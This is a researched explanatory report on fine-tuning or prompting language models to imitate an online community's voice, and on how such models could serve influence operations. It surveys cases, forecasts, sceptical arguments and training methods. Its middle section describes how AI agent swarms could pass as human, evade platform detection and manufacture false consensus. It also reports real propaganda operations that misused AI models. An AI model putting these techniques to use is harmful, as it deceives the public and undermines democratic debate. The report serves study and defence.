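# Language Models That Imitate a Community's Voice and Their Use in Influence Operations

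## What it means for a model to speak in a community's voice, and what influence operations are

Community-style alignment means adapting a language model so that its output matches the wording, tone and attitudes of a particular online community, such as a Reddit forum or a cluster of Twitter users who repost one another. Researchers use it to study groups that are hard to reach with surveys. Influence operations are organised efforts to shape opinion that hide who is behind them or their aims. The people who run them have for years paid writers to pose as members of the communities they target, and a model that writes like a member might do some of that work.

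### Language models and three ways to change how they write

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called an early one "autocomplete on steroids" (Breaking Defense, 2021). As with autocomplete, what the model writes depends on the text a person gives it.

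That starting text is the prompt, and prompting is the simplest way to change a model's style. A user describes the community, perhaps pastes in some of its posts, and asks for more in the same style, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, so that it writes in the community's style by default. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Someone marks one response in each pair as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses of that kind.

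A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can monitor use and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, then retrain and run it without the developer seeing its use. Users can prompt both kinds, and some developers also offer fine-tuning of their hosted models.

Chu, He and colleagues (2024) give an example of the research use in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image, identified six communities from who retweeted whom, and fine-tuned a copy of the open-weight model Llama-3 on each community's tweets. They wanted each copy to capture its community's "collective mindset" and answer in that community's voice, so that they could look for signs of eating disorders without questioning vulnerable people directly.

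### The vocabulary of influence operations

The field has no settled definitions. Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen, in a collection of advice for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), warn that authors and states understand even the basic terms differently. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* defines influence operations as efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity to affect public debate or decisions. The covert activity separates them from ordinary advertising and lobbying. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an influence operation.

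Astroturfing means making a paid or directed campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on the word "grassroots". According to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, Russian operators posed as American grassroots activists in 2016 and, after the election, organised rallies for and against the president-elect in New York on the same day.

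A synthetic persona is an invented person with a profile, a history and a voice, whose posts are partly or entirely written by a model. When one operator controls several personas that agree with one another, they can produce synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people share a view. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Facebook's term for groups of accounts or pages that work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. The term applies to conduct, regardless of whether the content is true, so it would cover fifty fake neighbours who all post an accurate complaint about a local factory but not one real neighbour who posts a false one.

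### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually want to know whether an operation mattered long before anyone can measure its effects. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, proposed a stopgap in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It sorts operations into six categories by how many platforms their content appears on and how many communities it reaches. A community here is a group of like-minded people who get content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Most of these examples come from his later essay for Jackson and colleagues.

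- Category One: the content stays on one platform and in one community. A network of automated Twitter accounts that only retweet each other belongs here. So does a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers, if its posts reach only people who already agree.
- Category Two: the content appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, and real users mostly ignored them.
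- Category Three: several communities share the content on several platforms. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage got this far in late 2020, when its tweets and videos began to spread among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela.
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the content uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks.
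- Category Five: a celebrity or politician amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, did so when he presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
- Category Six: the operation causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect such as a policy response or violence. Pakistan's government once summoned the Swiss ambassador because of an event that an operation known as Indian Chronicles had run.

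A campaign can move between categories. Nimmo treats a long operation as a series of moments, and he classifies Secondary Infektion as a Category Two operation that once reached Category Five.

The scale measures only potential impact. Content fails if nobody sees it, as Nimmo points out, but exposure alone does not make it a success. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. *Towards A New Toolkit* argues that the scale works badly for operations that do not need wide exposure, and cites a commercial service that ran political personas for clients. The AI developer Anthropic disrupted and described that service in 2025. The same problem applies to imitation of a community, because an account that spends a year making friends in one small forum stays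 in Category One, however much the other members come to trust it.

### The Internet Research Agency

The best-documented case of imitation by hand is the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, it began work in mid-2013 and trained over a thousand people. It first targeted Russians and Ukrainians, and later Americans.

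The US Senate Intelligence Committee drew on press interviews, leaked documents and court records to describe the agency's working conditions. In 2015 the agency had about 400 employees on 12-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift. Employees earned around 45,000 rubles a month (roughly $700), or up to 65,000 (roughly $1,000) if they wrote in English. The department that targeted the United States grew to more than 80 people by July 2016. Paying 80 people $1,000 a month would have cost a little under $1 million a year, though some earned more and some probably did not write at all.

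The whole operation cost far more than that. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, puts spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These figures cover Project Lakhta, a wider operation that included the agency and also targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, though DiResta and colleagues treat the 2017 figure as the agency's own budget. The money paid for rent, servers, advertisements and activists as well as wages, so the totals don't show how much the American campaign cost or how much was spent on writing.

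Output is easier to count. The material that DiResta and colleagues analysed, most of which the platforms had handed to the Senate, comprised:

| Platform | Accounts or pages | Items | Engagements (likes, shares and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3,841 | about 10.4 million tweets, 6 million of them original | about 73 million, on original tweets |
| Instagram | 133 | about 116,000 posts | about 187 million |
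| Facebook | 81 | about 61,500 posts | about 77 million |
| YouTube | 17 | about 1,100 videos | no figure |

DiResta and colleagues suspect that paid clicking may have inflated the Instagram total. The platforms also left out users' comments, which would have given some idea of how readers reacted.

The agency's staff studied how to pass as American. According to the February 2018 indictment in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*, they began in 2014 to track American political groups online, noting their size, how often they posted and how much response they drew. Two employees visited nine states that June. Managers circulated lists of American holidays, matched shifts to American time zones, and checked that posts looked like the work of Americans. A Texas activist, who thought the person asking was a fellow American, advised concentrating on "purple states", and the agency then used the phrase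 in its own instructions.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, a former employee told the Russian news outlet Dozhd that staff had to study tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans wrote and argued. They learned to avoid crude language because it put readers off. They could not promote Russia or its president, since the agency had concluded that Americans do not normally talk about Russia. Applicants to the better-paid Facebook department took a test of their English and knowledge of American politics. Courthouse News quotes an agency instruction never to use titles from the right-wing site Breitbart in a liberal group, with a matching rule for conservative groups.

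Much of the resulting material was harmless. DiResta and colleagues found that most posts on a typical page only reinforced a group's sense of fellowship. A Facebook page named "Army of Jesus" gathered over 216,000 followers with Christian messages. On 1 November 2016 it posted a claim that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, then returned to Christian messages the next day.

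One employee, Irina Kaverzina, later boasted to a relative that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people". Judging by the follower counts, many did. This does not show that anyone changed their mind as a result, and the Justice Department did not allege that the agency altered the election's outcome.

### The warnings of 2019 to 2021

Writing to quota in an office is an obvious candidate for automation. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released that version in November.

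CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) tested the successor, GPT-3, more directly, on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at producing many varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did well at expanding a headline into a story with a given worldview, and fine-tuning made the results more consistent. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, although that trial was small. It easily mimicked the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, but the researchers did not know how potential followers would respond. For the last two tasks, writing messages aimed at particular groups and changing people's views, a person worked with the model. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

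CSET expected GPT-3 to assist operators rather than replace them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted its researchers as writing that "No currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA." That judgement concerned a model several generations behind those of 2026, and CSET considered its results a low estimate of what such systems could offer.

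Using a language model still took technical skill at the time. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of an October 2021 workshop, listed as an open question when easy-to-use tools would reach the public. Such tools could bring in propagandists with no knowledge of machine learning. Chat assistants have since made this possible, and anyone who can describe a community in a sentence can ask for a post in its style.

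### Three meanings of "authentic voice"

CSET's QAnon result showed that GPT-3 could imitate the style, but not whether believers would accept what it wrote. An "authentic voice" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, a model speaks in a community's voice when it sounds like the members, using their vocabulary, tone, and usual level of anger or warmth. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's texts with the members' own. In one of their tests, Chu and colleagues checked whether a classifier that had learned to tell the six communities' real tweets apart could also assign the model's tweets to the right community.

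Holding a community's attitudes is different from writing in its style. A model holds members' attitudes only in the sense that it answers questions as they would. Chu and colleagues gave their models an eating-disorder questionnaire, and *Community-Cross-Instruct* (2024) used multiple-choice surveys on models adapted to Reddit communities. A model could use a low-carbohydrate forum's slang correctly while recommending foods its members avoid, or give all the forum's opinions in the style of an encyclopaedia.

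Comparing texts cannot establish whether a community's members accept an account. Acceptance depends on whether they reply to the account, follow it, confide in it or report it. It also depends on much besides the writing, such as how old the account is and who else vouches for it. The Internet Research Agency's writers won acceptance for many of their pages without sharing the attitudes they expressed. They had human judgement, months of practice and supervisors who corrected them.

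Operators now have an alternative to an office like that. A general-purpose model with a well-written prompt produces fluent posts that passably imitate many groups, at very little cost and without any training. The useful question is therefore what community-style alignment adds to what a prompted model already gives an operator.

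## Three views of the danger

How dangerous these models are depends on what held influence operations back before language models existed. Better imitation removes the obstacle if it was the labour of writing and managing thousands of convincing personas, but changes little if it was getting anyone to notice or care. Researchers who build community-aligned models mostly start from the separate problem that general-purpose models serve many groups of ordinary users badly.

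### Imitation at scale as a threat to democracy

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for alarm. The policy article, published in *Science* in January, has 22 authors, including computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. It contains no original experiment and uses other people's findings to argue what could happen.

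Schroeder and colleagues begin with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, which seems to have achieved little. One percent of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this only partly to technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. But they think the case shows the limits of any operation run by hand, because staff cost money, can post only so often, and cannot try out many versions of a message.

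A "swarm" would escape those limits. Schroeder and colleagues use the word for a set of AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them plan and act. The agents keep their identities and memories over time, and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. They adjust to people's reactions as these come in, need little human supervision, and can work on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule. The article lists five advances that make the difference:

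1. Agents can coordinate in real time. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to their surroundings and only check in with a central system from time to time, which leaves investigators with fewer orders to trace.
2. Agents can map a social network, find its communities and their beliefs, and approach each community with appeals that fit its culture.
3. Agents can pass as human. Platforms usually catch fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike. Realistic profile pictures, fitting slang and irregular posting times hide the likeness.
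4. Agents can improve by experiment. With enough data on reactions, they could test millions of small variations and spread the successful ones faster than any human team.
5. Agents can stay indefinitely. A persona that remains in a community for years can slowly shift its conversation, and eventually its language, symbols and sense of identity.

Community-style alignment would matter most for entering communities and passing as human. Schroeder and colleagues do not say whether an operator would have to train a model for this or could prompt one.

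The danger Schroeder and colleagues stress most is synthetic consensus. People judge an issue partly by what others seem to think. A swarm of fake accounts can post one claim in many unconnected communities, each time in the local idiom, and like its own posts. Someone who sees the claim among gardeners and again among veterans may reasonably take it for a common view, but might suspect a single source if the posts sounded the same. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to adjust their opinions to the apparent norm more than to evidence. Some will then repeat the claim themselves, adding real posts to the fake ones.

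Their argument about independence is partly statistical. When many people estimate something separately, their errors tend to cancel out, and their average can be more accurate than an expert's estimate. Suppose 100 residents guess how many houses a planned road would demolish, and each guess is typically off by 10, as often too high as too low. The typical error of an average of *n* independent guesses is the typical error of one guess divided by √*n*, so the residents' average will be off by about 1. If an operator adds 100 fake residents whose guesses are all 30 too high, the average of all 200 guesses will be about 15 too high. Yet anyone who believes the guesses came from 200 independent residents will think the average has become more accurate, with a typical error of less than 1.

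The same abilities could cause other harms. Agents could keep communities from agreeing on anything by telling each one a story tailored to it. They could harass a journalist or politician in a way that looks spontaneous. They could also spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seemed acceptable. People who conclude that much of what they read is fake may retreat to private groups or trust only famous accounts, which would leave ordinary people without an audience.

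Schroeder and colleagues call these claims conditional. They expect the harms mainly on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity, and think that a move to smaller communities or verified news outlets could soften them. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay for general readers, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst point to early signs. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-assisted network of 968 X accounts that impersonated Americans. Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises control of thousands of social media accounts whose activity looks natural. Both examples show demand for automated crowds, but neither establishes that the accounts can plan and adapt on their own.

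### The 2023 forecast and what has come true

Researchers had predicted much of this three years earlier. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues forecast seven changes, which they sorted by who runs operations, how they behave and what they publish:

| Area | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheap text makes campaigns affordable |
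| Actors | A bigger role for hired firms | Firms that automate their writing gain an advantage |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns | Automated writing is easy to scale up |
| Behaviour | More efficient use of existing tactics | Costly work, such as testing content on several platforms, becomes cheaper |
| Behaviour | New tactics | Models can hold personal conversations in real time |
| Content | More credible and persuasive messages | Models make up for a propagandist's weak grasp of the language or culture |
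| Content | Propaganda that is harder to discover | Models can word every message differently, where operators used to copy and paste |

Goldstein and colleagues also explained why a community's voice might matter. Some operations are discovered because a persona gets the community's slang slightly wrong, and they expected models to make fewer such mistakes. They left open whether a model adapted for influence would work better than a generic one. In one of their examples, a researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and then used it to post more than 30,000 times on the site. One person could evidently do this, but nobody compared the results with those of a generic model.

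The prediction about scale has held up best. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared the forecast with operations that their firm, Graphika, and other investigators had documented, and found that operations were producing more content, faster. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that uses language models to plagiarise, translate and edit mainstream news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025.

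The same comparison did not support the prediction that messages would become more credible. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found poor grammar, broken text and generic websites, and little engagement from real users. More recent evidence is mixed. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X have been adapting by behaving more like humans. The company is a vendor in this field, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the report is still a reason not to treat the 2025 findings as final.

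Surveys of known operations cannot show whether propaganda has become harder to discover, because they cover only the operations investigators have found. CopyCop's sites sometimes published articles that still contained the operators' instructions to the model, and mistakes like this make an operation easy to find. Careful operators will be scarce in such surveys, however many there are.

Some evidence supports a wider range of actors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. The cases include fraud and hacking as well as influence operations, and Anthropic picked them because they were notable. The cases show that many kinds of people misuse Anthropic's models, but not that the number of propagandists has grown.

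Hired firms do run major influence operations, but it is hard to attribute this to language models. Meta and the US Treasury have linked Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news outlets, to companies including the Social Design Agency. Meta was already removing Doppelgänger's accounts in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

New tactics have been slower to appear. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles users and writes messages to suit them. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers invented journalists, a think tank used as a front, and mass commenting. Goldstein and colleagues had already described Russian military intelligence using invented journalists, so the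 models seem to have helped with an old method.

### The view that wording was never the bottleneck

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) consider fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. They examine three fears: that generative AI will increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it better to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that a larger supply of false stories does not create more demand for them. Anyone who wants such stories can already find more than they could ever read. Heavy consumers of misinformation differ from other people in their appetite for it, which goes with strong partisanship and low trust in institutions. Extra posts also have to compete for the same limited attention.

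Higher quality may not help much either. It can conflict with producers' other goals, such as seeming authentic, according to *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper. A polished paragraph can look out of place in a forum where people type quickly and swear. This objection applies more to polish in general than to community-style alignment, which aims to make text seem authentic.

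The doubts about personalisation apply more directly to models that imitate a community's voice. A tailored message still has to reach the right person, and generative AI does little to improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen users. Simon, Altay and Mercier also cite evidence that tailoring has limited persuasive effects on most recipients, because people pay no attention to the messages. They consider it unproven that AI will make messages more personal and more persuasive.

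If an operator wants to turn a farmers' forum against a new water law, a community-aligned model might write posts that sound exactly like a farmer's. The operator still needs members to see the posts, read them and believe a newcomer over the people they already trust. On this view, those were always the difficult parts, and a human writer skilled at imitation could already have written the posts.

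Simon and Altay's later article, *Generative AI and elections*, again calls the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence" and advises readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems. Figures that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy collected from AI companies are consistent with this view. Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of its models' overall use in 2024, and just over 1% in the weeks before the American vote. Meta concluded that any impact of AI on that year's elections had been modest. Both companies were judging risks from products like their own, and Anthropic's figures include innocent questions about elections as well as propaganda.

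Renée DiResta, who led one of the analyses of the Internet Research Agency's posts, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns. But she considers it still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. She separates the two because an operation can get much better at producing material without getting any better at changing minds.

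Her opening examples show that the gain in production is broad. Propagandists working for the Iranian state used Anthropic's Claude to help write campaign doctrine and prepare a funeral for the Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to write articles. Drafting doctrine and planning a funeral are office work, so a model can make a propaganda organization more productive without imitating a member of a community.

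The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. The operation's posts reached few people. However, the institute relied on the authority of experts rather than posing as an ordinary member of a community, so the case provides little evidence about whether a familiar voice would have reached more people.

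Persuasion may also be the wrong test. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. Their team traced how invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread on social media and then turned up in Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. Such an operation could succeed without persuading anyone, but it would still need reach, which Simon, Altay and Mercier regard as scarce.

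### The case for building community-aligned models

Developers usually train models on the pooled preferences of many people. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that this produces a model for an "average" user who resembles nobody. A liberal forum and a conservative one may prefer opposite answers to a question about immigration. If training mixes their preferences, the model learns the majority's answer or a bland compromise. Users can describe what they want in a prompt, but many preferences are hard to put into words.

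Kumar and colleagues instead tell the model which community it is answering. An ordinary model estimates *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of an answer *y* given a question *x*. Theirs estimates *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), where *r* is the name of a subreddit, one of the topic forums that make up Reddit. They inferred preferences from votes on comments. Because older comments have had more time to collect votes, the researchers counted one comment as preferred over another only if it was posted later and still received at least twice as many upvotes. This gave them about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits.

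They then asked people to predict which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. Across eight subreddits, raters chose the community-aware model's answer 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%; the rest were ties. The gap was widest in r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%) and also large in r/AskWomen (51.1% to 36.7%), but results for history forums were mixed. Earlier research had found that models lean liberal and reflect men's voices more than women's, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that community context can partly correct this.

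The raters were imperfect stand-ins for community members. Only 58% used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for a few minutes first. The rival model was trained similarly but without the subreddit's name. The result therefore supports the idea that giving a model information about the community helps, but it does not show that training works better than a good prompt to a much stronger model.

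Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in values, such as whether they favored religious tradition or secular reasoning, or material security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 leading models of the time. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range matched only 41% of the human preferences.

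This narrowness limits what later models can learn. Someone who has lost a relative may want a reply that draws on faith. If a model offers four secular replies, that person cannot register the preference, and nobody can train a model on it. Zhang and colleagues' simple remedy was to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries, which they released as the Community Alignment dataset. The groups they study, nations and people with broadly similar values, are far larger than a forum. Their results also suggest that models have already learned many perspectives that they rarely express, and that prompting alone can elicit some of them.

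Other builders want to study or protect communities. Chu and colleagues see uses in moderation and public health, since their questionnaire distinguished pro-anorexia communities from those critical of diet culture. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) want to include communities that cannot pay people to label training data, so their method learns from posts that members already accept.

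The researchers who build these models also worry about their own methods. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model tuned to a community may repeat the community's stereotypes, reinforce an echo chamber and reveal sensitive information about members. Gerard and Volkova point out that members who stay silent or have left do not shape the model, although its use may affect them. They add that cheaper alignment could help communities with few resources, or help others exploit those communities' data. They do not consider their method ready for general use.

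Impersonation gets less attention. Kumar and colleagues describe their models as essentially trained to write comments that should get high upvotes in the right subreddit. Someone running an influence operation would want much the same thing, yet their discussion of ethics does not mention fake members. Builders still have a good reason to pursue this ability, because a model cannot serve a community well if it cannot predict what the community would find helpful or offensive.

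### Where the views part

These arguments disagree, or simply talk past one another, on six points:

- Closeness of imitation: Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to pass as members of a community. The builders mostly test whether an adapted model comes closer than an unadapted one, which is an easier standard to meet.
- Cost: those who fear swarms think that human labour limited earlier campaigns. Simon, Altay and Mercier place the limit in attention and demand, which cheaper writing does not change. Neither argument isolates what an operator saves by adapting a model instead of prompting one.
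- Actual use: operators clearly use language models. It is less clear whether any of them have adapted a model to a particular community, or have run anything that deserves to be called a swarm.
- Effect on opinion: Schroeder and colleagues expect apparent agreement to shift what people think. DiResta treats the effect of campaigns on opinion as unresolved, and the work on Storm-1516 suggests measuring what people talk about as well.
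- Detection: fluent and varied text removes the repetition that gave older networks away. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy nevertheless found many operations easy to spot, though nobody knows how many they missed.
- Remedies: Schroeder and colleagues want to make fake crowds expensive to run. If demand and distrust matter more, limits on what models can write will achieve little. The builders would also lose something if developers restricted community-style alignment itself, and Gerard and Volkova ask for consent and oversight by the communities concerned.

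## How a model is trained to write like a community

Researchers have four main ways to make a model write like a community. They can name the community in a prompt, add examples of its posts, fine-tune the model on those posts, or train it to favour the kinds of reply that the community accepts. Each takes more work than the one before, and the published comparisons do not always show that the extra work gives better results.

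### Naming the community in a prompt

A role prompt is an instruction to respond as a particular person or group. *Community-Cross-Instruct* tested a role prompt with instructions to give the answer that best fitted the opinions of a named subreddit's members. This can work without any data collection, because language models are trained on large amounts of internet text, which often includes discussions in or about the subreddit.

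A role prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training, which may be outdated or stereotyped. It also works best when the community has a name, as the subreddit r/keto does. A cluster of Twitter users who repost one another usually has no name, and a short description may miss what sets it apart. But Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) found in *Handle with CARE* that giving two Gemini models a subreddit's name helped them match its general attitudes but hardly helped them predict its reactions to particular news stories.

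### Adding example posts

The next step is to add some of the community's posts to the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

Real posts seem to guide a model better than descriptions of a community do. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave models either basic information about a subreddit, a summary of it written by another model, or its raw conversations. Every model compared did best with the raw conversations. The task was still hard, and the best of 17 models picked the reply that a community would prefer, usually from about four options, 40% of the time. Accuracy was also lower for subreddits with few subscribers, which the models had probably learned less about.

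A model given example posts can still get the tone wrong. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models the past comments of individual Reddit users and asked for new ones. The generated comments understated joy and overstated anger.

Putting examples in the prompt also has practical problems. The model must process them again with every prompt, and a small model may fail to do the task it was given. *Community-Cross-Instruct* reports that when 300 comments came before a survey question, the open-weight model Llama-3.1 often replied with text unrelated to the question.

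### Fine-tuning on posts

During fine-tuning, the model predicts the community's posts one word at a time. After each batch of posts, a training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the words members used become more likely. To save memory, researchers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

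In *CommunityLM*, an early example, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. The most likely next word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "liar" for the Republican copy and "hero" for the Democratic copy.

They then tested whether the copies had picked up each party's attitudes. For each of 30 people and groups from a national survey, each copy completed a sentence 1,000 times, and a separate program rated the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used these ratings to predict which party's voters viewed each person or group more favourably. The best version was right 97% of the time. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model without fine-tuning, was right 93% of the time, or on about one fewer of the 30, when its prompt began with "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican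 equivalent.

The fine-tuned models also copied heavily from their training tweets, which contained about 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's. To reduce repetition, Jiang and colleagues advise training for fewer rounds and not always choosing the most likely next word. Copying does little harm in a study of opinions, but it makes the output weak evidence that a model can produce new statements in a community's voice.

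GPT-2 models could continue a text but were poor at answering questions. To address this, *Community-Cross-Instruct* (2024) had a stronger model, GPT-4o, read batches of 50 posts on one topic from several communities, then write a question likely to divide them and an answer on behalf of each. On taxing legal marijuana, for instance, the answer for r/Liberal was to spend the revenue on public services, while the answer for r/Anarcho_Capitalism was to keep taxes minimal or have none. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1 and GPT-3.5 on the answers for each community.

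They tested the copies with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote from the same collection of posts. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the ones GPT-4o attributed to the community, averaged over five political and three diet subreddits.

| Method | Llama-3.1, politics | Llama-3.1, diet | GPT-3.5, politics | GPT-3.5, diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example posts in the prompt | 21.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 59.1 |
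| Subreddit's name in the prompt | 61.6 | 65.8 | 51.2 | 64.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning and the name | 63.0 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 65.7 |

Fine-tuning easily beat example posts, but just naming the subreddit did about as well as fine-tuning in most cases. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5 on politics, where fine-tuning led by almost eight points. That lead disappeared on topics absent from the training data, where naming the subreddit scored 64.2 and fine-tuning scored 62.6.

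The test may even overstate how well fine-tuning works, because GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test answers. The researchers acknowledge this and had people check some of the answers. The method also teaches attitudes more than style, so a model trained on GPT-4o's tidy summaries of what r/Liberal thinks won't necessarily write like someone who posts there.

### Turning tweets into training examples

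Chu and colleagues, whose team included several of the same members, used the community's own words instead. Their six communities came from clusters of Twitter users, so they could not rely on names a model would recognise.

The researchers dropped retweets and replies, then removed links, hashtags, emojis and mentions of other users from the remaining tweets. Next, they measured each tweet's perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts the text. They treated low perplexity as a sign of quality and kept up to 10,000 of the lowest-perplexity tweets per community. Two communities had fewer than 10,000 tweets, one focused on body image (about 3,300) and one critical of eating-disorder content (about 2,900).

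The researchers then wrote 20 general instructions, such as "What would you tweet?", and paired each tweet with one chosen at random. From these pairs, the model learned to respond to a request for a tweet with something a community member had written. The researchers also mixed in 52,000 examples of other tasks from Alpaca, a public training set, so that the model would still follow ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning a copy of Llama-3 for one community took about three hours on four H100s, Nvidia chips for training AI models.

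For comparison, they gave Llama-3 without fine-tuning up to 250 shortened tweets from the community in its prompt. Both versions wrote tweets on 27 topics about dieting and eating disorders, few of which came up often in the training tweets. The researchers discarded output from the fine-tuned model that closely resembled a training tweet, which guards against the copying in *CommunityLM*.

An annotator who knew eating-disorder communities on social media then read 300 pairs of generated tweets, one from each version, and chose the tweet in each pair that fitted the community better. The criteria were in-group language, familiar themes, capitalisation and whether the message made sense. The annotator chose the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 pairs, or 83%. This margin is large, but it depends on one person's judgement.

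The classifier that assigns tweets to communities gave a similar result. It scored 0.74 on new real tweets, 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the prompted model's, where 1 would be perfect and guessing would give about 0.17. Fine-tuning therefore made the output more recognisable, but it was still much less recognisable than real tweets.

Chu and colleagues also compared the meaning of the generated and real tweets by measuring the distance between the two collections. Fine-tuning brought them closer than prompting did in five communities. In the keto and diet community, for example, it reduced the distance from 1.19 to 0.50. In the community that discussed weight-loss drugs, fine-tuning increased the distance from 0.90 to 1.99. One guess is that selecting training tweets for low perplexity favoured advertisements, which tend to be predictable. The paper's sample training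 tweet from this community reads like an advert for diet pills.

For most communities, fine-tuning also made the generated tweets' mix of emotions and level of toxicity more like those of the real tweets. The evidence on harmful content is more limited, because the two annotators who read 360 real and generated tweets agreed on a category of harm for only 41.

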